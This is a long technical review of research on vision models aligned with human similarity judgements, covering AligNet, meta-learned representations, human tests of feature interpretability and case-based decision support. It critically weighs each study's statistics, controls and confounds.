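The models improved most on coarse-grained triplets, as the researchers had predicted. They improved less on fine-grained triplets, and DINOv1, the best model at that level, did not improve at all. The other models' fine-grained gains are a little surprising, because THINGS triplets mostly compare different kinds of object and contain little information about distinctions within a kind. The researchers suspect that the students picked up the finer distinctions from what the teacher had learned before it was trained on any human data.

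The aligned models score higher than people on two of the three types. This is possible because the human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others, and a majority is more predictable than an individual.

Suppose 70% of people would choose the leaf as the odd one out and 30% would choose the dog. A model that always chooses the leaf will match the majority of five people about 84% of the time. A person from the same population will match the majority of four others only about 61% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. A score of 68% on coarse-grained triplets is therefore good, but the highest possible score could be considerably higher.

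The aligned models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is zero when one pair gets all the probability and highest when each gets a third. They used people's response times as a sign of human uncertainty. On coarse-grained triplets, the rank correlation between model entropy and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the aligned ones. Response time is only a rough guide to uncertainty, since its correlation with how much people disagreed about a triplet was 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the type of triplet.

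Some of this improvement came from copying a stronger model rather than from human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to THINGS. On coarse-grained triplets, the mid-sized classifier still rose from 36% to 56%, compared with 68% for full AligNet, so nearly two-thirds of its gain did not depend on the human data. Models like DINOv2 did need the human data to improve. DINOv2 fell from 57% to 49% with the unfitted teacher and rose to 69% with the fitted one.

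Some models hardly needed retraining. With only a fitted linear transformation and no AligNet, a mid-sized SigLIP model scored 68.2% on coarse-grained triplets, compared with 68.5% with full AligNet. The mid-sized classifier scored only 41% with the same kind of transformation. A plausible reason is that SigLIP had already learned most of the relevant distinctions from captions, so a linear transformation could bring them out, whereas the classifier's training had never required it to represent them clearly.

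Language training alone did not close the gap between models and people in 2025. When asked in words, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large image-and-text model, chose the same odd one out as most people in 61.3% of coarse-grained triplets, which was better than any of the original vision models but worse than all the aligned ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gemini had to state its choice, while the researchers inferred the vision models' choices from their internal similarities.

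### Does alignment make the models better at other things?

The main test was one-shot classification. The researchers froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its representations using one labelled picture per category, and tested it on many new pictures. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold.

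Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the fitted teacher with an unfitted one. They report that most of the one-shot improvement came from the teacher model and the distillation method, and that fitting the teacher to human judgements added a small but consistent and statistically significant amount.

AligNet also helped the models classify some unfamiliar images more accurately. It improved every model on tests in which a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and then has to recognise others, such as poodles. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that models tend to misclassify. Results were mixed on blurred or noisy pictures and artistic renditions, with the SigLIP models getting slightly worse. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the benefit across such robustness tests was negligible or negative,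 so gains measured on one generation of models may shrink on the next.

Learning human-like distances cannot replace ordinary training. The researchers trained one network from scratch using only AligNet's triplets. It matched human choices on THINGS almost as well as the other students, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

The paper's supplement does not test whether people understand the aligned models better either. No participant had to say what a feature responds to, predict a model's answer or make a decision with the model's help. Muttenthaler and colleagues call the aligned space "more structured and interpretable" based on two-dimensional maps in which animals and food form separate clusters from furniture and musical instruments. These clusters suggest that the space is easier to describe in broad terms, but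 they do not show that anyone can use it to explain a particular output.

The supplement's one experiment on the models' internal changes used the 200 pairs of images on which the AligNet version of a classifier and the version with the unfitted teacher disagreed most. Each pair came from a single category, such as two red pandas or two golf carts. The researchers asked 49 people to rate how similar the pairs were in content, ignoring superficial visual features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned model's similarities and −0.12 with the other's. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned model placed closer together. This is strong evidence of agreement on meaning, although the instruction to ignore appearance favoured a model that does the same.

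Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for context or for systematic differences between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgement has flaws that a technical system may be better off without. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* addresses the lack of context.

### Human-like distances without human judgements

AligNet shows that developers can build human-like structure into a model, but it doesn't explain why people's representations have that structure. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose that it comes from having to learn new tasks quickly. A painter may need to know an apple's colour, while someone hungry needs to know that it is a fruit. Nobody can know in advance which property will matter next, so a representation must make many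 properties easy to pick out. To test this idea, the team trained models to learn new tasks from a few examples (meta-learning), then checked whether the distances between the models' representations had become more human-like.

The training required thousands of meaningful tasks, which came from applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, another model trained on images and captions. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity down into a large number of units, only a few of which are active for any given image. Many of these units correspond to recognisable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. Each unit became a task in which the learner had to predict whether an image activated the unit and how strongly. This produced 7,251 training tasks on about 118,000 photographs, none of which appeared in the later comparisons with people.

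In each round of training, the system received 120 images in sequence, with about half of them activating the chosen unit. It made a prediction for each image and received the correct answer along with the next one. Because the unit changed from round to round and the system got no description of it, the system had to infer the rule from earlier answers. It had three parts:

- a pretrained image model, which stayed fixed;
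- a linear transformation of that model's features, which training could change;
- a small transformer network, which used the transformed features and the earlier answers to make predictions.

For the comparisons with people, the researchers discarded the transformer and kept only the transformed features. As in the work of Peterson and Attarian, the result is a linear transformation of a trained network's features, but this one was trained without similarity judgements.

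They tried this with four image models: CLIP, SigLIP2, DINOv3 and MAE, which is trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. They scored each representation by how probable it made people's actual choices, compared with guessing. For each comparison, they calculated the probability that the meta-learned representation explained the group's choices better than the original one. A probability near 0.5 means the data do not favour either representation. A probability near 1 means the improvement is almost certainly real, but it does not measure how large the improvement is.

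For the 4.7 million THINGS choices, this probability was above 0.99 for all four models. It was also above 0.99 for all three types of Levels triplet, except for CLIP on fine-grained triplets (0.62). Demircan and colleagues also used data from two experiments in which people learned hidden rules by trial and error. In the first, 91 people learned to sort objects into two categories, for example by whether they belonged in a kitchen. A simple learning algorithm predicted their choices better with the meta-learned features for every model, with probabilities of 0.94 for SigLIP2 and above 0.99 for the rest. In the second, 82 people learned which of two objects would earn a higher reward. The improvement was clear for DINOv3 and MAE but absent for SigLIP2 (0.55) and CLIP (0.51).

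The meta-learned features were also better at predicting brain activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Those recordings came from only three people, although each completed 12 sessions.

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. First, they trained a model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to work out which task it faced. This model usually matched people's behaviour less well, and it was a worse match for all the higher brain regions. This supports the idea that learning to learn has an effect beyond that of exposure to the tasks.

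Demircan and colleagues also tried replacing the tasks. Tasks based on CLIP's raw features, which mix concepts together, generally produced less human-like behaviour, as did tasks from an earlier layer of CLIP, which concern textures and parts of objects. They conclude that the tasks need to be both conceptually clean and high-level. The evidence for this is weaker because the alternatives also had far fewer training tasks (768 and 499, against 7,251), which might explain some of the difference. For brain activity, the choice of tasks made no consistent difference.

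The study compares meta-learned features with the original models and with these variants, but not with AligNet, so it cannot show which method produces more human-like features. Like AligNet, it also leaves open whether people would find the new features easier to understand. The method uses no human judgements, but it still depends on human input because its tasks come from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. The researchers acknowledge that these tasks are limited to the kinds of concept CLIP can represent. Captions reflect the distinctions people find worth mentioning, such as whether something is an animal or a piece of furniture. The experiment makes a good case that the pressure to learn quickly brings out human-like structure, but some of that structure may already have been in the tasks.

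## Do people understand the features of human-aligned models better?

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that Julien Colin and colleagues published in 2026. In the larger one, people tried to locate and describe the features of six image models. Models whose coarse-grained geometry was closer to people's tended to have more legible features, but six models are too few to establish a relationship, and scores from the AligNet paper suggest the opposite. In the smaller one, people were much better at locating features in a version of one model that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgements than in the original. This is stronger evidence that alignment can make features more legible, though the human judgements may not have been the cause.

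### Who decides that a feature is interpretable

Earlier work that called human-like representations interpretable rarely tested whether people understood them. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, compressed VGG's 4,096 features into at most 64 dimensions that best predicted people's similarity ratings in Peterson's dataset. The predicted similarity of photographs *i* and *j* is (*BF*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>T</sup>(*BF*<sub>*j*</sub>), where *F*<sub>*i*</sub> lists the features of photograph *i* and *B* is a matrix with one row for each new dimension. Six dimensions explained about 60% of the variance in people's ratings of animals, roughly as much as all 4,096 unweighted features. Jha and colleagues found most of the dimensions interpretable, with broad categories appearing before finer ones. That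 assessment appears to be the researchers' own, since the people in the study supplied similarity ratings.

In an earlier analysis, Hebart and colleagues extracted dimensions from people's odd-one-out choices and tested whether people could understand them. As Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) recount in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, 20 participants named each dimension after seeing pictures sorted along it, and 20 judged where new pictures belonged on it. Similarities computed from these placements correlated strongly with those from the statistical model of the choices, so people can evidently understand the dimensions. But a network trained to imitate the choices may use other features that nobody can name. Colin and colleagues point out that later work on aligned networks, including AligNet, typically treated better prediction of human judgements as a proxy for interpretability.

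Other researchers compare models with existing records of human knowledge. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, use a graph that links specific concepts to general ones, such as "cardiologist" to "doctor" or "Montreal" to "Quebec". They measure how closely the relationships a model has learned follow the graph. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares image features with concepts that annotators have marked in the data. The paper's reason is that neither the design nor the accuracy of a feature-finding method guarantees that the features match human concepts. People compiled the graph and marked the concepts, but neither study's score depends on anyone looking at a feature and working out what it responds to.

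Some studies use another model, rather than people, to interpret features. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched for 1,448 everyday concepts among the features of Gemma 2, a Google language model. A language model had written a description of each feature, and their program matched the concepts to these descriptions. Searches for "fox" kept returning features related to Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic descriptions.

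### Why earlier tests with people were hard to compare

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest earlier test with people, which collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw some pictures that strongly activated a unit and some that barely activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. None of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the newest models seemed harder.

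In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the larger of the two 2026 studies, Colin and colleagues showed that participants could partly solve this task by elimination. If the pictures that barely activate a unit show corn, and one of the new pictures also shows corn, the other is probably the answer, even if the participant has no idea what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about the unit. Without elimination, people should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the network ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, by 83% to 80%, but its gain over these baselines was smaller, at 23 points against about 26.

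Individual neurons are also awkward to test because networks seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. One neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated patterns. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that superposition affects some models more than others, so comparing models by their neurons can hide real differences between them.

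The larger 2026 study therefore tested features found by sparse autoencoders, the technique that Demircan and colleagues used to create training tasks. All six models are vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of small patches. For each patch, a mid-sized model produces 768 numbers. The autoencoder does the following:

1. It converts the 768 numbers into 7,680.
2. It keeps the 38 largest and sets the rest to zero.
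3. It rebuilds the original 768 numbers by adding up 38 directions, each multiplied by one of the numbers it kept.

Training adjusts the directions to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. Because only 38 directions can be active at once, each direction, or feature, tends to specialise in one kind of content, such as a texture or a part of an object.

These features are partly a product of the autoencoder. The numbers it rebuilt captured between 71% and 90% of the variance in the originals, depending on the model. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, only 50% to 84% of the features had a close match in it. But this had little effect on the comparison, since using only the matched features changed no model's score on the clicking task by more than 3.3 points out of 100.

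### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned to name objects from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled pictures, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures with captions. All six are mid-sized except ViT-S, which is smaller.

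To choose features that mattered for recognising objects, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's representations to name ImageNet categories. They took one photograph from each of 559 broader categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer for that photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the model.

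In each trial, a participant saw a synthetic image designed to activate a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. Participants in the clicking task then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Those in the other task described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed attention checks. Of these people, 228 did the clicking task, according to *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same experiment. The rest wrote 4,470 descriptions.

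Clicks need careful scoring because some features cover much more of a picture than others. Let *p* be the share of the new photograph's pixels where the feature is no more active than at the clicked point, and let *p*<sub>*μ*</sub> be the same share for a point of average activity. The score, which Colin and colleagues call localizability, is

- 0.5 × *p*/*p*<sub>*μ*</sub> if the clicked point is below average;
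- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p*<sub>*μ*</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>*μ*</sub>) otherwise.

A click on the most active point scores 1, and one at a point of average activity scores 0.5. For example, one feature might respond only to a dog's nose, so that activity is below average in 80% of the photograph, while another might respond to grass across half of the image.

| Where the click lands | Score for the nose feature | Score for the grass feature |
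|---|---|---|
| More active than 70% of the photograph | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| More active than 90% of the photograph | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The first click misses the nose but hits the grass, so the same percentile rightly gives different scores. The formula implies that random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5*p*<sub>*μ*</sub>, which is 0.5 for the grass but only 0.35 for the nose, so Colin and colleagues are not quite right to treat 0.5 as chance. If anything, the score penalizes features that occupy a small area.

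The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs, as scored by a copy of CLIP. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, while descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as scored by a language model that compares sentences. People interpreted the features, but software scored their descriptions, and the CLIP model used to score plausibility was also one of the models being tested. Replacing it with six other image-and-text models gave similar results, and all six ranked ViT-B highest and SigLIP lowest among the five mid-sized models.

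### Which models were most legible

The table shows each model's median legibility scores, followed by its alignment with human judgements. Coarse-grained alignment is the share of odd-one-out choices the model matched on THINGS. Fine-grained alignment comes from NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements about much subtler visual differences.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
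| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Coarse-grained alignment, THINGS (%) | 47.5 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 40.8 |
| Fine-grained alignment, NIGHTS (%) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 85.1 |

ViT-B's features were 6 to 15 points easier to locate than those of every foundation model. Their descriptions were also more plausible, and agreement was higher. The three measures of legibility were strongly correlated with one another (0.80 to 0.84). Models that performed better were not more legible. Localizability had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, which is not statistically significant with six models, and it was not significantly correlated with performance on dividing a picture into objects either.

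The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are drawn. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks using a second heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that ViT-B is easier to understand than the two weakest models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that supervised models are easier to understand in general.

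The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. The photographs and categories came from ImageNet, and supervised vision transformers of this kind learn from its labels, so their most important features for this task probably activate on the labelled object. A participant could then do well by ignoring the explanation and clicking on the main object. The researchers had found a similar shortcut in the older task by removing the useful pictures, but they describe no equivalent check for clicking. They also did not test features that help foundation models with other tasks, such as judging depth.

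### Does coarse-grained alignment predict legibility?

Alignment on THINGS correlated with localizability at 0.84 (*p* = 0.036) and with both plausibility and agreement at 0.85. Correlations were weaker for coarse-grained triplets from Levels, the dataset from the AligNet paper, at 0.71 for localizability (*p* = 0.110) and about 0.6 for the other two measures. Fine-grained alignment did not predict localizability, with correlations of −0.41 on NIGHTS and 0.20 on Levels. Alignment on triplets that tested category boundaries correlated with localizability at 0.58. Relying on the same regions of a picture as people do had a correlation of only 0.14.

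Colin and colleagues conclude that a feature is easier to understand when the model organises the world into the same broad categories as people. This is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results on Levels neither confirm nor contradict those on THINGS. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. The lack of a significant correlation for fine-grained alignment also does not show that such alignment has no effect.

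The paper calls its figures rank correlations, but 0.84 is the Pearson correlation of the published scores. Their rank correlation is 0.77, with a *p*-value of about 0.10. Scoring the clicks with the second type of heatmap also lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.77.

Another problem is that the researchers tested 33 correlations, between three measures of legibility and eleven other properties of the models. Seven were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two on average. This suggests that some of them reflect a real pattern, but the correlations with THINGS would not remain significant after a standard correction for 33 tests.

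The correlation among the four foundation models alone is 0.73, so the difference between supervised and foundation models does not seem to fully explain the overall correlation. Still, four models can't establish much. Colin and colleagues did not change any model's alignment, and they acknowledge that six models are too few to separate properties that tend to occur together.

### Two papers rank the same models differently

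A bigger problem is that Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured alignment on THINGS for four of these models, before applying AligNet, and got nearly the opposite ranking.

| Model | THINGS score, Muttenthaler and colleagues (%) | THINGS score, Colin and colleagues (%) | Localizability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 39.3 | 47.5 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 | 50.6 | 86.0 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
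| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 41.9 | 71.0 |

Across these four models, localizability correlates with alignment at 0.99 using Colin's alignment scores and at −0.89 using Muttenthaler's. The two sets of scores also conflict on the coarse-grained triplets in Levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues report 36% for ViT-B and 57% for DINOv2, but Colin's positive correlation on Levels would be very unlikely if ViT-B had scored that far below DINOv2.

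Part of the explanation may be that "ViT-B" refers to two different networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained their own on ImageNet, while Colin and colleagues took theirs from timm, a public library with versions of ViT-B that differ in training data and method. If so, Muttenthaler's low score belongs to a different network from the one whose features people found easy to locate, and the −0.89 is partly a result of this mismatch.

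That cannot explain the gap in DINOv2's scores, since both teams used a publicly released model of the same size. The two scores differ by more than nine points, almost as much as the best and worst models in Colin's data. The difference probably comes from how each team computed similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues represented each whole picture with one vector, the CLS token, from the model's second-to-last layer. They compared pictures by the dot product, which depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. Colin and colleagues took their features from individual patches in the last layer. If they also computed alignment from those features, or used cosine similarity, the scores could easily differ.

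Such choices also vary by type of model. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an earlier study of odd-one-out accuracy, tried two layers for supervised ImageNet models and reported the better score, but used one fixed layer for models that learn without labels, which gives the supervised models a small advantage. Before using alignment to predict legibility, researchers should score the same networks by the same method and check that their ranking holds for other reasonable layers and similarity measures. Until then, the correlation is weak evidence that coarse-grained alignment makes features legible.

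### Compact features are easier to understand

Locality, which is how far a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the picture, was a better predictor. Colin and colleagues computed it from the heatmaps with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity:

*H* = (√*n* − *L*<sub>1</sub>/*L*<sub>2</sub>) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *L*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of their values, and *L*<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a four-pixel heatmap, values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0, values of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.59, and values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give 1. The formula doesn't include the positions of the active pixels, so a compact patch and scattered dots with the same pixel values get the same score.

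Locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This is probably because people can identify what a compact feature represents, such as a wheel, but have to guess what several large regions have in common when a feature is diffuse. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task.

Some of the link between locality and legibility could be circular, because the same type of heatmap is used to measure locality and score the clicks. Plausibility has a related problem, since a small crop around a diffuse feature's peak misses much of what activates it. But scoring descriptions against whole photographs left the models in nearly the same order, and agreement is scored without heatmaps. The flaw in the click score also puts compact features at a disadvantage. Locality therefore seems to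 influence legibility, although the evidence comes from the same six models.

### One model with and without alignment

The smaller experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares two versions of one model. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin and colleagues used DINOv2 and a version that the creators of NIGHTS had trained further on the dataset's human judgements. That training moves pictures closer together in the model's space when people see them as similar. The researchers also included DINOv3 for comparison, and analysed clicks from 119 people on the same kind of trial as in the larger study.

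| | Localizability (%) | Match with NIGHTS judgements (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 after alignment | 86.8 | 95.5 | 77.0 |

Alignment raised localizability by 15.6 points, to about the level that ViT-B reached in the larger study. The aligned model's lead over both other models was statistically significant after allowing for differences between participants and between pictures, but DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 was not. There was weak evidence that the differences between models were concentrated among the features that mattered most for classification, which an explanation would also be most likely to mention.

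This result is surprising because NIGHTS contains fine-grained judgements, and in the larger study fine-grained alignment did not predict legibility across the six models. The two findings are compatible, though, because the six models' NIGHTS scores all lay between 83.5% and 87.8%, which left little variation for detecting an effect, whereas the aligned model scored 95.5%. The extra training may also have improved coarse-grained alignment, which the researchers did not measure here.

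Locality offers another explanation. The aligned model's features were visibly more compact and simpler, and they relied less on the rest of the scene. Colin and colleagues suggest that this loss of context may explain the seven-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet. If so, people may have found the features easier to locate because the model had discarded information, and its more human-like distances may have mattered little. A developer might get the same benefit by training for compact features directly.

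The experiment can't separate the effect of human judgements from that of further training on similarity, because it has no version of DINOv2 that received the same amount of extra training on similarity choices from another source, such as an unaligned model. When Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this kind of control for AligNet, much of the classifier's gain in alignment occurred without the human data, and the same could be true of gains in legibility.

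The result also covers only one model family, one set of judgements and one task. Colin and colleagues did not ask people to describe the aligned model's features, and a feature can be easy to point to but hard to name. They consider training on broader odd-one-out judgements promising, but neither study tested AligNet's models.

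## Do people make better decisions with human-aligned representations?

People who use a model usually care more about whether it helps them make better decisions than about what its features respond to. The most direct evidence comes from *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). Laypeople classified pictures much more accurately when a human-aligned model chose the examples for comparison than when an ordinary model did. However, it is unclear how much of the improvement alignment caused, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with experts or with current vision models.

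### Choosing which past cases to show

Liu and colleagues studied tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A program holds a collection of labelled X-rays and has to choose which ones to show a person who is judging a new one. It measures how far each labelled X-ray is from the new one in a model's representation, then follows one of three rules:

- Justification shows the model's prediction together with the nearest X-ray that has the predicted label.
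- Neutral support shows the nearest X-ray from each class and keeps the prediction hidden.
- Persuasive support shows the nearest X-ray from the predicted class and the furthest one from the other class.

Under the neutral rule, the person sees the pneumonia case and the healthy case most similar to the new X-ray, and decides which matches better. Under the persuasive rule, if the model predicts pneumonia, the person sees a very similar pneumonia case next to a healthy case that looks nothing like the new X-ray. This pushes the person towards the wrong answer when the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues don't recommend the persuasive rule for real use, and include it only as another way to test a representation.

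All three rules work well only if pictures that are close together in the model's representation also look alike to people, and training on labels alone does not ensure this.

### Training on labels and similarity together

To get a model that classifies accurately and also has human-like distances, Liu and colleagues trained it on both kinds of data at once. They started from ResNet-18, a standard image network, and minimised

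*λ* Σ<sub>labelled pictures</sub> −log *p*(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *λ*) Σ<sub>triplets</sub> max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0)

The first part is the usual classifier loss, where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label *y* of picture *x*. The second part uses triplet judgements, in which a person saw a reference picture *r* and chose *a* as more like it than *b*. The distance *d* is the straight-line distance between two representations. The loss for a triplet is zero once *b* is at least one unit further from the reference than *a* is. For example, if *a* is 2.0 units away and *b* is 2.4, the loss is 0.6, and it falls to zero when *b* reaches 3.0.

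The constant *λ* sets the balance between learning from labels and learning from similarity judgements. At 1 the model uses only labels, which gives an ordinary classifier, and at 0 it uses only similarity judgements, so it cannot classify. The human-aligned models used 0.5.

The two kinds of data sometimes conflict, because a person may judge a butterfly to be more like a moth than like another butterfly. About 16% of the butterfly and moth judgements and 21% of the X-ray judgements contradicted the labels in this way. Liu and colleagues trained some versions on all the judgements and others with the contradictory ones removed.

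### A control with simulated people

Before recruiting participants, the researchers tested the method on 2,000 pictures of two fictional insect species. Head size and body size determine the species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. A simulated person judged similarity by a weighted distance over these four features, and the researchers varied the weights to make these judgments more or less suited to the task. In the setting shown in the table below, the insect that the simulated person judged most similar to the one being classified belonged to the same species 92% of the time. The table shows how often the simulated person classified insects correctly with each model's examples.

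| What the model learned from | Neutral support (%) | Persuasive support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Labels and triplets derived from labels | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| Labels and all the simulated person's triplets | 88.0 | 99.6 |
| Labels and the filtered triplets | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| Labels and triplets with both candidates from one species | 96.0 | 99.8 |

The triplets derived from labels serve as a control. They assume that two insects of the same species are always more alike than two of different species, so they contain no information about perception. Examples from a model trained with these triplets were less helpful than examples from a model trained on labels alone, which Liu and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting. The gain from the filtered triplets therefore cannot come simply from using a triplet loss or repeating the labels.

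The last row supports the same conclusion. If both candidates belong to the same species, choosing between them gives no information about the reference's species. These triplets could only teach the model how the simulated person sees insects, and they worked as well as the filtered set.

However, similarity judgements do not always help. Adding all the triplets made neutral support slightly worse than using labels alone. In another setting, where the simulated person looked only at tail and texture, the filtered triplets brought almost no benefit (75.9% against 75.3%). Human-like distances help with a decision only when people notice something relevant to it. The simulation is also a best case, because the same formula produced both the training judgements and the final decisions, and real people are much less consistent.

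### The results with people

Liu and colleagues' first human experiment used 200 photographs of two butterfly species and two moth species, and 4,000 triplet judgements from 80 online workers. The second used 3,166 chest X-rays and 2,000 judgements from 100 workers. New participants then classified test images, each shown beside one example from each class. The researchers hid the model's predictions so that people would focus on similarity.

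| Examples | Butterflies and moths (% correct) | Chest X-rays (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, aligned model | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Neutral, ordinary model | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Persuasive, aligned model | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Persuasive, ordinary model | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Random example from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |

With neutral support, the aligned model's examples beat the ordinary model's by 34.8 points for insects and 15.3 points for X-rays. The paper's abstract reports smaller gains of 17.8 and 13.2 points over random examples. Random examples are the more informative baseline for insects, because the ordinary model's examples were worse than random ones and so misled people. For X-rays, the ordinary model's examples were about as helpful as random ones.

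Neither experiment included people who saw no examples. The results therefore show which examples are better, but not how useful examples are, meaning how much better people do with them than without them.

The models were also far more accurate than most of the people they were helping. The ordinary classifiers got 97.5% of the insects and 97.3% of the X-rays right. Laypeople who saw the aligned model's neutral examples got one X-ray in five wrong, and would have done much better by using the model's answer. There can be good reasons to leave the decision to a person, such as the law or information that the model lacks. But these experiments don't test whether a person with the model's help can outdo the model or notice its mistakes. The classifier made only one mistake on the 40 test insects, so people had only one chance to catch an error there.

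### What caused the gain?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the aligned model finding examples that look more like the new picture. To test this, they showed people each model's nearest example from the predicted class and asked which looked more like the new picture. People chose the aligned model's example 53.2% of the time for insects, which is slightly but significantly more than half. For X-rays they chose it 51.6% of the time, which is not significantly more than half.

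These preferences are far too weak to explain the rise in accuracy from 60.5% to 95.3%. Suppose people always chose the better example when one was clearly better and otherwise guessed. A preference of 53.2% would then mean that the share of test pictures where the aligned model's example was clearly better exceeded the share where it was clearly worse by only about 6 percentage points.

The examples from the wrong class may explain the result. Someone who judges by resemblance chooses correctly when the example from the correct class looks closer to the test picture than the example from the wrong class, so both examples matter. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to compare the two models' wrong-class examples. But a model that is better at finding look-alikes should also find wrong-class examples that look more like the test picture. That would make the choice harder, which makes the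 result more difficult to explain.

A simulated judge, trained on people's similarity judgements, rated the aligned model's wrong-class example as closer to the test picture 97.5% of the time. When classifying insects with neutral examples, it scored 87.5% with either model's examples. Real people scored 95.3% with the aligned model's examples and 60.5% with the ordinary model's. The ordinary model's examples evidently confused people in some way that the simulated judge did not capture.

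The X-ray results raise a different doubt, because people did 15 points better with the "aligned" models' examples even though those models may have been hardly more aligned than the ordinary ones. According to a table in the paper's appendix, the aligned models agreed with 56% to 60% of human triplet judgements, depending on the version, and the ordinary ones with 57% to 59%. The accompanying text gives 72.2% for the best aligned model, which does not match the table.

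The comparison also has design weaknesses. The aligned insect model described each picture with 50 numbers and the ordinary one with 512, so the models differed in size as well as training. The size difference probably did not create the gain, because the simulated judge did worse with a 50-number version of the ordinary model. A more serious concern is that everyone in a given insect condition saw examples chosen by the same trained model for the same 40 pictures. The tiny *p*-values therefore show that other people would probably react to these examples in the same way, but not that another training run or another set of insects would produce equally good examples. The control with triplets derived from labels, which is the best evidence that human perception matters, was never run with people.

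The experiments show that the choice of representation can greatly affect people's decisions, even when two models classify equally well. They provide much weaker evidence that agreement with human similarity judgements caused this effect.

### Persuasion and justification

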